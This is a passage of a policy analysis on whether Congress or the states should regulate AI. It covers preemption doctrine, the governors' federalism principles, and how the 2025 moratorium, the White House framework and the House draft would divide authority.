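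Colorado's law on automated decisions regulates the use of AI, but it also places duties on developers of decision tools and of components that they intend for such tools. *A Missing Word* concedes that some of these component makers may be model developers, whom the House draft would protect from the Colorado law. The same duty could then be valid against one supplier and invalid against another, even though both contributed to the same rejection.

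The two tests conflict most clearly when a hospital retrains an open-weight model on its own records to help doctors read scans. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and change them. Any harm would fall on the hospital's patients, and states have long regulated medical care. But this retraining is fine-tuning, which counts as development under the House draft. If a state required the hospital to test the retrained model before using it, that requirement would count as regulation of local medicine under the scope test and of AI development under the stage test.

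The draft's exception for activities after deployment does not clearly help. The original developer deployed its model when it published the weights, so everything the hospital did came after deployment. But if retraining produces a new model, the hospital was working before that model's deployment. A regulator would have to decide how much retraining makes a model new. An older federal law could also override both tests. It bars states from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones, as Bullock notes in his history, so if the retrained model counted as a device, the federal government would have a role in a single hospital's scans.

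Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to imitate a woman's grandson and takes her savings, and she sues the company that trained the model. Her loss is local, and state law ordinarily covers fraud. But she claims the company should have trained the model to refuse, and if she wins, the company may retrain it for every customer in the country. If oversight is divided by stage (development or use), whether the suit is a federal or state matter depends on whether a court looks at the company's conduct or the swindler's. If oversight is divided by scope (national or local), the answer depends on whether the court looks at the effects of its judgment or at her loss. If the user had instead shut down a regional power grid, the harm itself would be national.

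Truth on the Market warns about a statute that makes developers jointly and severally liable for fraud by their users, so a victim could collect the whole loss from the developer. The text of the statute concerns conduct, but in practice it forces developers to change how they build their systems. Ordinary negligence law can have a similar effect, but it also applies to car makers and landlords, and federal proposals usually exempt such "generally applicable" laws. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, writes that existing cases give little guidance on what the phrase would mean for AI, and that courts could take some years to give a clear answer.

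States can write their laws to avoid part of the problem. Idaho's chatbot law does not make a model's developer liable for violations by someone else's chatbot service. Texas bars its attorney general from seeking civil penalties over an AI system that nobody has deployed. Both limits keep state law closer to regulating the use of AI, although Idaho's also protects the company best placed to fix a faulty model.

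### The argument for the line

The case for dividing oversight by stage rests on three premises, each partly true: Washington has more expertise in advanced AI, one state's rules on development affect other states, and states know more about how their residents use the technology.

Bullock argues that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more regulatory capacity than the states, and that only it can realistically handle complex national security projects. He cites the Illinois audit law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but does not give any state agency explicit power to write them. A federal department with decades of practice in writing rules could fill in the details. He also thinks officials need years to learn this work, so Congress should have them start before an emergency.

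One objection is that capacity is useless if the agency does not want to use it. Bullock admits that the Commerce Department, which would run the House draft's scheme, may not make it a priority, since the commerce secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The improvised order in June also reflects poorly on federal expertise, but it supports Bullock's narrower point that the government should build the capacity in advance.

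Others doubt that the states would do better. Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025), in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum*, use California to argue that states will probably be less able than Washington to resist pressure from the AI industry, and that letting states take the lead weakens American leadership on AI abroad. National governments face industry pressure too. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, argues that industry self-governance explains why regulation has become fragmented in both the United States and China, despite China's more centralised system. Federal regulators would still rely on the companies for information.

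The premise about spillovers is stronger. Training an advanced model is so expensive that a company will usually train one for the whole country instead of one for each state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warns that a company might withhold a product from the entire country to avoid breaking a single state's law on models.

A hypothetical example shows how this can lead states to the wrong decision. A safety rule costs developers $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected harm, spread evenly over 50 states, so the country gains $150 million. But each state avoids only $4 million of harm, so a state that is home to all the developers and counts only its own gains and losses would reject the rule. If the same rule cost $300 million, the country would lose $100 million by adopting it, but a state with no developers might still want the rule because it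 would get $4 million of protection while developers elsewhere paid.

Real states are less narrow than the one in this example. California regulates frontier developers even though it is home to most of the relevant companies' employees. The example also shows that spillovers do not always justify overriding state law. The danger that states will do too little is a reason for a federal floor, a minimum standard that they may exceed, and only the danger that they will do too much justifies a ceiling, which they may not exceed. Rules on use can also spill over. Truth on the Market points out that even a well-intentioned one can burden interstate commerce, and that courts look at what a law does rather than its label.

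The reason for letting states regulate how AI is used is their local knowledge. Tennessee, which has a large music industry, was the first state to protect music artists from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The city of Portland, Oregon, restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions such as unlocking one's own phone. A business can comply by turning the software off, and people in other cities can choose different rules.

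This premise is weaker for products that work the same way everywhere. A general-purpose chatbot behaves much the same in Utah as in Maryland, and legislators in either state have no special knowledge of it. People in the two states do differ in how much risk or inconvenience they will accept. That is still a reason for state power, but it concerns values more than knowledge, and it applies equally to how a company trains the chatbot.

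### Harms that begin in training

The most important objection is that choices made in developing AI cause many of the harms people suffer when it is used. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) accepts that splitting authority by stage has "some intuitive appeal" but argues that the split "breaks down under scrutiny". A company that only offers someone else's model to the public cannot see the training data or change the weights. If the model discriminates or produces sexual images of real people without their consent, ARI argues, only the developer can correct it. States limited to regulating use would then be responsible for the harm but unable to regulate its cause.

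ARI overstates this. It claims that the only evidence of unequal treatment by an algorithm is in records that developers control, but the employer in the hiring example could find unequal results in its own files. Some deployers also have the model's weights, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model has them. Many protections for children, including age checks and parental controls, are part of the product and don't require changes to the model.

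The objection is still right about harms that no product-level measure can stop. Filters do little to restrain an open-weight model, because a person who runs it at home can remove them. A state can punish that person, but it cannot make the model less capable of the harm without regulating its developer. The same is true when a filter works badly. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer will change as companies get better at controlling finished models.

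States could try to regulate results instead of methods. A law might forbid anyone in the state to offer a chatbot that encourages minors to self-harm, and let the company choose between filtering, retraining and staying out of the state. Such a law passes the stage test in form, but Bullock expects courts to look at a law's function, so the House draft could preempt a law that companies can obey only by changing how they develop AI. *A Missing Word* doubts that such a law would "specifically" regulate model development, as the draft requires, and argues that few state laws have that effect anyway. If Congress wants states to regulate results, it could avoid years of litigation by writing that into the statute.

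### What scholars say about dividing roles

Scholars who study federalism and technology mostly doubt that anyone can settle the division in advance. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in 2025, Frazier called the question of which issues "belong" to the states or to Washington a seemingly perpetual inquiry. In *Technology Federalism*, Kohler (2025) describes states as "regulators of first resort" for several new technologies on which Congress has been slow to legislate. On that view, states often begin regulating a technology before anyone has decided whether it is their responsibility.

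Electricity is the most useful precedent in Bullock's history, because Congress divided its regulation by stage. Americans began to power their homes with electricity in the 1880s, when a generating station had to be within a few miles of its customers and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. As power travelled further, courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, and in 1935 Congress gave federal regulators authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales while leaving retail sales to the states. The governors propose a similar line, but Congress drew its line about fifty years after electricity reached homes, in response to a specific gap in regulation that the courts had exposed.

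Airport noise has always been harder to classify, because it affects both interstate travel, a federal matter, and the sleep of people who live nearby, a local one. Courts, Congress, federal agencies and local governments worked out an answer over decades, as jet engines arrived and airports grew. Bullock argues that nobody could have settled it a few years after the aeroplane was invented, because modern airports did not exist.

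He nevertheless agrees with much of the governors' division. In an ideal world, he writes, the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI development, since this is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He objects to drawing a broad and lasting line before Congress knows what it wants to regulate. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) similarly conclude that legislators need not settle the final division "all in one go".

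The history is a weaker guide if AI changes much faster than electricity did. Congress cannot wait fifty years to address a risk that may become serious in two, which favours giving Washington power over the most dangerous development now. Rapid change also makes any fixed boundary more likely to go out of date. The governors want regular reviews of safeguards, but the coverage doesn't mention any reviews of the division of roles.

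Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, prefers cooperative federalism, in which federal and state governments share authority over the same subject and states can experiment. The tools he considers include federal baselines, joint rulemaking and waivers. A waiver lets a state depart from the national rule with a federal agency's permission. It would suit the hospital well because the agency could rule on the request without deciding whether the hospital was developing AI or using it. The state could ask to set its own testing requirement for retrained medical models, and the agency could judge whether that requirement would burden anyone outside the state.

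## How Congress can override state law, and the governors' test for it

The governors' proposal does not change any law by itself. A state AI law remains enforceable until the state's legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down, or Congress overrides it. Congress can do so in ways that leave states with a lot of power or almost none. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which binds state judges as well as federal ones, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on what Congress intended, which courts infer mainly from the statute's wording.

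### Express, conflict and field preemption

Express preemption comes from a clause in a federal statute. If that clause does not cover a particular state law, courts can still find implied preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for members of Congress, divides implied preemption into conflict preemption and field preemption.

Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. An obstacle can be enough even if a company could comply with both laws (Duke University, 2022). The Supreme Court has also found it impossible to comply with both a federal and a state law even though a company could have avoided breaking either by taking its product off the market.

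Field preemption applies when federal rules on a subject are so extensive that they leave states no room to add their own, or when the federal interest in the subject is dominant. It is the most drastic form of preemption because it displaces even state laws that agree with federal law. The Supreme Court has found it in areas such as nuclear safety. But the Court has refused to infer it merely because federal regulation is detailed, so a long AI statute would not automatically exclude the states.

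### One federal floor and one federal ceiling

Congress usually creates a floor, which states may exceed, with a savings clause, a provision that protects some state laws from preemption.

Federal law on gift cards sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. Congress requires the money on most cards to last at least five years, and under the statute's savings clause a state law does not conflict with the federal one if it protects consumers more. California's existing ban on expiry dates for most gift cards therefore stayed in force. The federal law made a difference mainly in states with weaker rules or none, where shoppers gained the five-year minimum.

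The Federal Meat Inspection Act sets a ceiling on state regulation of slaughterhouses by barring requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California had forbidden slaughterhouses to process animals that could not walk, although federal rules allowed some such pigs to be slaughtered after inspection. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced California's rules. Slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules, but the Act's wording barred California from going further than the federal ones.

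The ceiling ended California's attempt to improve on federal standards inside the slaughterhouse, but the state could still regulate how farmers house pigs, which the federal act does not cover. States can sometimes enforce standards even on subjects a ceiling covers. The Supreme Court has read two statutes with similar wording, on pesticides and medical devices, as allowing state rules that match the federal ones. It has also let states give injured people a right to damages that federal law does not provide. The range of subjects a ceiling covers can therefore matter as much as the strictness of the federal standard.

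### A strict state chatbot law and a weaker federal one

Suppose Congress requires chatbots to remind users under 18 every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and one state requires the reminder every hour. The state also requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account, and it lets parents sue for damages if a company breaks either rule. The table shows what would probably happen to the state law under five versions of the federal statute.

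| Federal statute | Hourly reminder | Parental consent | Parents' right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with a savings clause | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ceiling on reminders only | Falls | Survives | Survives for breaches of the consent rule |
| Ceiling on all child safety rules for chatbots | Falls | Falls | Falls, unless the state enacts a rule matching the federal one |
| No preemption clause, and no sign that Congress wanted uniform rules | Survives | Survives | Survives |
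| Congress takes over the field of child safety in chatbots | Falls | Falls | Falls |

If the statute had no preemption clause, a court would ask whether the federal and state laws conflict. A company that gives a reminder every hour also satisfies the three-hour rule, so it can obey both. But if Congress had chosen three hours deliberately, for instance because it thought children would ignore more frequent reminders, the hourly rule would be an obstacle to the federal aim and would be preempted. The consent rule might survive. If the federal statute also forbade companies to collect the family details they needed to obtain a parent's consent, companies could not obey both laws, and the consent rule would be preempted too.

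Under field preemption, the state could not even copy the three-hour rule into its own law. Parents might still be able to sue under a law of general application, which covers a type of conduct whether or not AI is involved. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines go ahead, although federal law occupied the field of wholesale gas sales. It did so because the antitrust law was aimed at all businesses, not gas companies in particular.

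Children would get the federal reminder under all five versions. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have given them nothing, because it would have blocked state AI laws without putting a federal rule in their place, whereas a ceiling sets a standard, even if a low one. Hung objects that the moratorium would have barred states from regulating whether or not their laws conflicted with federal law.

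A savings clause also protects less than its wording suggests. Under the savings clause in the federal car safety statute, a manufacturer that meets federal standards can still be liable at common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. The Supreme Court held, partly because of this clause, that the statute did not expressly preempt her suit. It then held that federal law preempted the suit by implication, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. If Congress passed an AI statute that preserved ordinary lawsuits and let developers choose among safety methods, a developer could make Honda's argument. Congress could reduce that risk by explicitly ruling out implied preemption.

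### Limits on Congress

Federal law overrides state law only if Congress had the constitutional power to pass it. Congress can regulate AI companies through its power over interstate commerce, but it cannot order states to pass laws or refrain from passing them, a limit known as the rule against commandeering.

The leading recent case is *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, but a federal statute barred states from authorising it. The Supreme Court struck the statute down because it gave orders to state legislatures. The Court held that a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and regulates private people or companies, not states.

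A statute that tells states not to enforce their AI laws could still be valid, because the Court warned in the same case against relying on how Congress phrases a provision. The statute that deregulated airlines also bars states from enacting or enforcing certain laws, and the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of those laws. A court could likewise read an AI moratorium as giving companies a right to build and sell AI free of state AI rules. Hung thinks the 2025 moratorium strained the limits of permissible preemption. The airline precedent makes that argument hard to win, though no court has had to decide it.

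Congress also cannot make state officials run a federal programme. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local law enforcement officers do background checks on gun buyers. Congress could require AI developers to undergo audits, but it could not make Maryland's agencies check the audits. It would have to use federal staff or persuade the state to help, probably by paying it.

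Congress usually gets around this limit by paying states, but the Supreme Court has restricted how much financial pressure it can apply. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), it did not let Congress threaten to withhold all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, while the Medicaid threat put more than 10 percent of an average state's budget at risk. Congress could therefore probably offer states a modest new grant in return for suspending their AI laws, as long as the condition was clear and related to the grant's purpose.

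Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress to attach conditions to funding. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, describes a case in which the Trump administration required states to help enforce immigration law in order to receive transportation grants. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the conditions were unlawful, partly because Congress had not authorised them. Bullock thinks states would have at least a decent chance of winning a similar case against conditions tying broadband money to AI laws, although the broadband statute makes officials' decisions unusually hard to challenge. He adds that even an unlawful threat can work, because some states would give up an AI law to avoid waiting years for the money.

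### Limits on the states

The Constitution also limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule, called the dormant commerce clause, is the main constitutional basis for challenging state AI laws without a new federal statute.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in. Most of the cost of compliance fell on farmers outside the state, because Californians eat a lot of pork but produce very little. According to Bullock, the main lesson is that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately discriminates against businesses from other states.

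Opponents of state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The case concerned an Arizona rule that would have required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that some state AI safety proposals would fail this test because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislatures, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety laws.

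Bullock is probably right about the best-known state laws on frontier models, but *Ross* helps opponents of those laws more than his summary suggests. Five of the nine justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against the moral benefit of treating pigs better. A judge might find it easier to weigh costs against benefits for an AI law that mainly prevented financial losses from fraud.

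A state that put heavy requirements on outside developers and exempted its own would very likely lose under either approach. Congress can also permit state laws that would otherwise burden commerce too much, if it does so in unmistakable terms. A national framework could therefore make some state AI laws safer from challenge than they are now.

### Why an executive order is not enough

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it cannot displace a state law unless a statute gives it that effect. Before President Trump signed his December 2025 order, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote that an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" but that Congress theoretically could, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state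 AI laws via an executive order*.

A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress has given the agency authority to make rules on the subject, and a president can tell the agency to start writing one. Agencies mostly lack that authority over AI. Bullock points out that the Federal Communications Commission regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preempting state AI laws, thinks the commission is highly unlikely to succeed in preempting them. The Federal Trade Commission could publish a statement claiming that existing federal law overrides a state AI law, but such a statement generally has no preemptive force, so an opponent of the state law would still have to persuade a court.

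### The governors' conditions for preemption

The governors' test is the Principles of Federalism, which the National Governors Association first adopted in 1993. The revision of September 2026 sets the following conditions:

- **A national problem.** Federal action should be limited to problems of national scope that individual states, or groups of states acting together, cannot adequately handle.
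- **Clear words from Congress.** Only an Act of Congress may preempt state law, Congress must state its intention clearly, and nobody should presume preemption.
- **Narrow scope.** Congress should preempt only as much as it needs to for a clearly stated national objective.
- **Room for state standards.** Congress should accommodate earlier state action where possible, and let states keep standards that are similar to the federal ones or stricter.
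- **State enforcement.** States should be able to enforce the national standard themselves.

The governors also want federal agencies to consult the states and the NGA before making rules that affect state authority, and failure to do so will "weigh heavily" in their assessment. The principles don't require the same consultation for every bill in Congress, although they call for states to take an active part in designing joint federal-state programmes. The four leaders of the AI council went further on television, where they asked lawmakers to work with states on the national standards, according to Stanciuc.

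Some of these conditions are older than the dispute over AI. In an earlier version, presumably the one adopted in 2015, the National Governors Association already asked Congress to let states keep stricter standards. But it did not require Congress to state preemption clearly, restrict preemption to Acts of Congress or ask for state enforcement, and it did not mention AI. In the 2026 revision, the governors also added public health and safety, torts and business regulation to the fields in which they strongly discourage preemption. Most state AI laws fall into at least one of them.

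The test is stricter than the law in two respects. Courts let agencies preempt state law when Congress has authorized it, so the rule about Acts of Congress is a policy demand rather than current doctrine. Courts also find preemption that Congress never put into words, so governors who want explicit language will have to get it from Congress. Courts presume that Congress has not displaced states' traditional powers unless it clearly meant to. The governors cite a case that applied this presumption, but the Congressional Research Service writes that the Supreme Court has used it inconsistently. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply at all when a statute has an express preemption clause, and lower courts have since disagreed about what that means.

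### Applying the test to a floor and a ceiling

| Governors' condition | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| National problem that states cannot adequately handle | Depends on the subject | Depends on the subject |
| Clear words from Congress | Can pass | Can pass |
| No wider than the national objective requires | Usually passes | Passes only if stricter state rules would defeat the objective |
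| Stricter state standards remain | Passes | Fails unless Congress exempts them |
| States can enforce the national standard | Passes if Congress allows it | Passes if Congress allows it |

A federal floor passes the governors' test most easily, though not automatically. If the three-hour chatbot reminder were a floor, the hourly state rule would survive, as would a state rule identical to the federal one. A governor could still object that states can protect children from chatbots without federal help, or that only a federal agency could enforce the reminder.

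A ceiling on chatbot reminders would be much harder to defend. Child safety and business regulation are traditional state subjects, and a state can regulate a chatbot offered to its own residents. Congress would need to show that different reminder rules endangered some national objective. The convenience of one rule might count as such an objective, but if it always did, the condition would exclude almost no federal ceilings.

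The governors' test is hard to apply to a federal ceiling on safety rules for frontier models. These models' most serious risks are national, and the governors assigned them to Washington in November. Yet under the Principles of Federalism, Congress should let Illinois keep its audit law if it is stricter than the federal standard. A separate passage forbids displacing "supplemental" state statutes unless there is "a clearly articulated national interest", which implies that such an interest could justify displacing them. It is unclear from the text whether this exception also covers the stricter standards that Congress is supposed to leave in place.

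One way to reconcile the two passages is to treat existing and future laws differently, since the governors ask Congress to protect states that "have developed" stricter standards. Congress could set a ceiling for new state laws and exempt existing ones. Illinois would keep its audits, but Ohio could not adopt the same requirement a year later. This would be a poor basis for a national system, because what a state could require would depend on when it acted. It would also give every legislature a reason to pass something quickly while a federal bill was pending. A floor would avoid both problems, but companies would still face different state standards.

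Field preemption clearly fails the governors' test because it would displace even state standards that match the federal ones. A moratorium without a federal standard also clearly fails, because it would leave states with nothing to enforce.

### Whether the governors oppose all preemption

The governors accept that Congress may sometimes override state law. Under the principles, federal intervention is "occasionally necessary", but preemption should be "the exception rather than the rule". The council's AI principles anticipate a national framework, and its leaders asked Congress to take care when overriding state laws. They oppose preemption that is broad, implied or imposed by the executive branch alone.

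Governors' earlier statements mostly fit this position. In 2025 Republican governors praised President Trump's budget bill but urged congressional leaders to remove its AI moratorium, according to the Republican Governors Association's *Republican Governors Praise One Big Beautiful Bill*. That December, Cox favoured an alternative to the president's order that would protect children and American competitiveness, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). After the White House published its framework in March 2026, the NGA was concerned about the centralisation of AI regulation more broadly, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

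At least one governor has gone much further. According to Bullock, Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, supported broad preemption of state AI laws to get rid of his own state's law on automated decisions, which he had signed. So a governor's view of preemption can depend on which law it would remove.

The test has political force but is not legally binding, so a court deciding whether a federal AI statute overrode the Illinois audit law would not consider whether Congress had met the governors' conditions. The governors accept that states cannot nullify federal law, and the remedies they list are public criticism, lawsuits and refusing to spend state resources on enforcing it. The NGA's executive committee can also vote to amend the principles, so the conditions could change while Congress is working on a bill.

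## What the competing federal proposals mean by a national framework

President Trump, the sponsors of the main AI bill in the House of Representatives and the governors all want a national framework, but they mean different things by it. Congress could write extensive safety rules and leave every state law in force, or it could block state AI laws without setting any rules for companies. The 2025 moratorium came close to the second option, and the later plans fall somewhere in between.

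The table compares five federal measures with the governors' principles. The December 2025 order and the autumn 2026 accord are not statutes and cannot displace state law, but both are part of the administration's position on who should regulate AI.

| Measure | What states could not do | What states would keep | How long | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforce laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI | Laws of general application and laws that facilitate AI | Ten years, later cut to five | None |
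| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly, but they risk lawsuits and the loss of grants | All their laws, unless a court blocks one | Until a president revokes it | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulate development, unduly burden lawful uses, or penalise developers for what others do with their models | Laws of general application, zoning, and rules for the state's own use of AI | No end date | Child safety measures, existing regulators and industry standards |
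| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | Laws on use and deployment, laws of general application, and common law remedies | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits for the largest frontier developers |
| Voluntary accord, autumn 2026 | Nothing | All their laws | No legal term | Companies' promises of internal and external reviews |
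| Governors' principles, November 2026 | Not specified | Power to protect people and govern the use of AI | Not specified | Federal action on national and international risks, with independent reviews and incident reports |

Only the House draft and the governors' principles call for binding safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced models.

### The moratorium of 2025

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, such as hiring software. States could have kept laws "facilitating" AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

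The moratorium did not distinguish between development and use. It would have stopped states from enforcing an hourly reminder in a children's chatbot or a bias audit of a hiring tool, both of which the governors would leave to the states. Ordinary fraud and negligence law would have survived because, as Bullock notes, the moratorium exempted laws of general application. Seeking a compromise, its supporters shortened it from ten years to five before the Senate removed it.

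A reasonable argument for a pause is that Congress needs time to write a national rule, and states may pass dozens of conflicting laws in the meantime. But a pause also removes much of the pressure on Congress to write one. Companies that already have relief from state laws have little reason to accept federal duties in exchange for it, and after ten years without state rules, Congress would have less experience to draw on.

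Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill. NASCIO (2025), the state technology chiefs' association, wrote to Congress in opposition. It favours coordination between federal and state governments, and much of its objection concerns timing. It argued that preempting states "before a federal framework is even in place" would jeopardise public safety, privacy and equity. Congress left preemption out of the final defence act.

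### The December 2025 order

After failing twice in Congress, the administration used its existing powers. Trump's order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. A state with such a law could lose part of its federal broadband money. The order also told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The National Governors Association summarises the order's aim as a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

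Under the order, officials were to exclude child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI from the preemption they recommended. These exceptions applied to the proposed statute, not to the lawsuits. But the order created no new grounds for suing a state, so the task force would have to rely on existing ones, such as the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce, and defeat state laws one at a time.

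States kept legislating after the order. Illinois passed its audit law in May 2026. Connecticut required employers who give notice of mass layoffs to tell the state whether AI was a reason, and Virginia ordered a study of independent safety verification. Colorado, however, replaced its law on algorithmic bias with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The order had singled out the old law for criticism, but the state's governor had also wanted to get rid of it, so the order may have had little influence on the change.

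This record probably understates the order's effect, because the statute book does not show any bills that legislators dropped for fear of losing broadband money. Still, the threats clearly did not stop the states with the most ambitious plans. The order's most visible product is the set of recommendations that the White House published three months later.

### The White House framework of March 2026

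The framework covers seven areas, including child protection and worker training, and the last is preemption. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration regards as a matter of interstate commerce and national security. It also asked Congress to bar state laws that "unduly burden" lawful uses of AI or penalise developers when someone else uses a model to break the law.

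The bar on regulating development is close to the governors' own division of roles, but the other two would substantially restrict how states regulate the use of AI. If a state required a parent's consent before a child under 16 could open a chatbot account, the rule would burden a lawful activity, talking to a chatbot. It would survive only if a court or a federal official decided that the burden was not undue. If a swindler used a chatbot to imitate a woman's grandson, a state could prosecute him but could not fine the company whose model he used, even if the company had ignored repeated warnings about such scams.

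The framework would preserve state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but only if they apply generally rather than specifically to AI. A law against sexual images of children would qualify, even when applied to AI-generated images. A law written specifically for chatbots might not, and many of the newest child safety laws are written that way. The White House would also let states decide where data centres go and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

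The White House asked Congress to set federal rules on parental controls, age checks, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents in states with no chatbot law would probably benefit. The framework offers much less on the most advanced models. It recommends relying on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead of creating a federal AI rulemaking body. It would give national security agencies the expertise to evaluate these models but would not require companies to submit to evaluation.

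The administration's views on safety have shifted since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In June Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government for a security assessment before release. Bullock writes that senior officials also considered mandatory licensing, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. The March framework is therefore a better guide to what the White House wants to stop states from doing than to what it would accept in a federal safety law.

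### The preemption clause in the House draft

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on 4 June 2026, two days after news of Trump's order on security assessments. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The law firm DLA Piper's guide to the draft, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), lists uniformity and preemption among the sponsors' stated reasons for it.

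Rep. Jay Obernolte's proposal would bar states for three years from enacting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists laws of general application, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI as exempt. In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

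The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts some of the affected state laws by name:

- **Laws to "federalize".** These are the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose main duties would become federal ones.
- **Laws to preempt.** One is a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The other is part of a California law on watermarks, hidden or visible marks that identify AI-generated images, sound and video.
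- **Laws to preserve.** Besides rules on deployed products, the list includes product liability, civil rights, labour, copyright and consumer privacy law.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement in either case. The difference lies in whether a federal duty takes the state law's place. (The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the Illinois law would survive, but Trahan's list and the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis both suggest otherwise.)

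The draft imposes no equivalent duty for training data or watermarks. Instead, a federal standards agency would test a template for documenting models and develop voluntary standards for marking AI content. On these two subjects, the draft would have roughly the same effect for three years that the moratorium would have had for ten. Trahan's office objects that the training data law applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to the largest companies. That is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it doesn't justify exempting Google or OpenAI.

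The draft also leaves a gap for companies with less revenue. It counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million, a condition that the state laws do not have. If a start-up with $40 million in revenue raised enough from investors to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, California's law would require it to publish a report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents. Under the House draft, the start-up would not have to do either for the federal government, and California could not enforce its own law, because the preemption clause covers the development of any model, whatever the developer's size. The sponsors may not have intended this, and Congress could fix it by limiting preemption to companies that the federal rules cover.

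The breadth of the clause depends mostly on the word "specifically", which Bullock places between "relating to" and "expressly", two phrases from existing federal statutes. A clause that preempts every state law "relating to" a subject covers even laws with only a loose connection to it. The federal law on junk email preempts only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can look at the state law's text. No earlier preemption clause uses "specifically regulating", so courts have no firm precedent for reading it. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* credits the draft with largely preserving state authority over deployment, but questions where development ends and whether states would have enough room to deal with other problems.

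Bullock is more worried about laws that don't exist yet. The California, New York and Illinois laws are first steps, and he expects states to pass stronger ones from 2027 to 2029 as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny. The draft would block those stronger laws. The loss would be small if Congress updated the federal rules as quickly as states would have updated their own, but its record on AI gives little reason to expect that.

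### What happens after three years

If Trump signed the draft on 31 December 2026, preemption would end on the last day of 2029. Trahan's office presents the expiry date as a way to force Congress to keep paying attention. The safety duties would not expire, so from 2030 the federal rules would work more like a floor, which states could add to unless a court found a conflict. The draft also authorises $100 million a year for the agency in charge, but only through 2029, so Congress would have to settle the agency's funding and the states' powers at about the same time.

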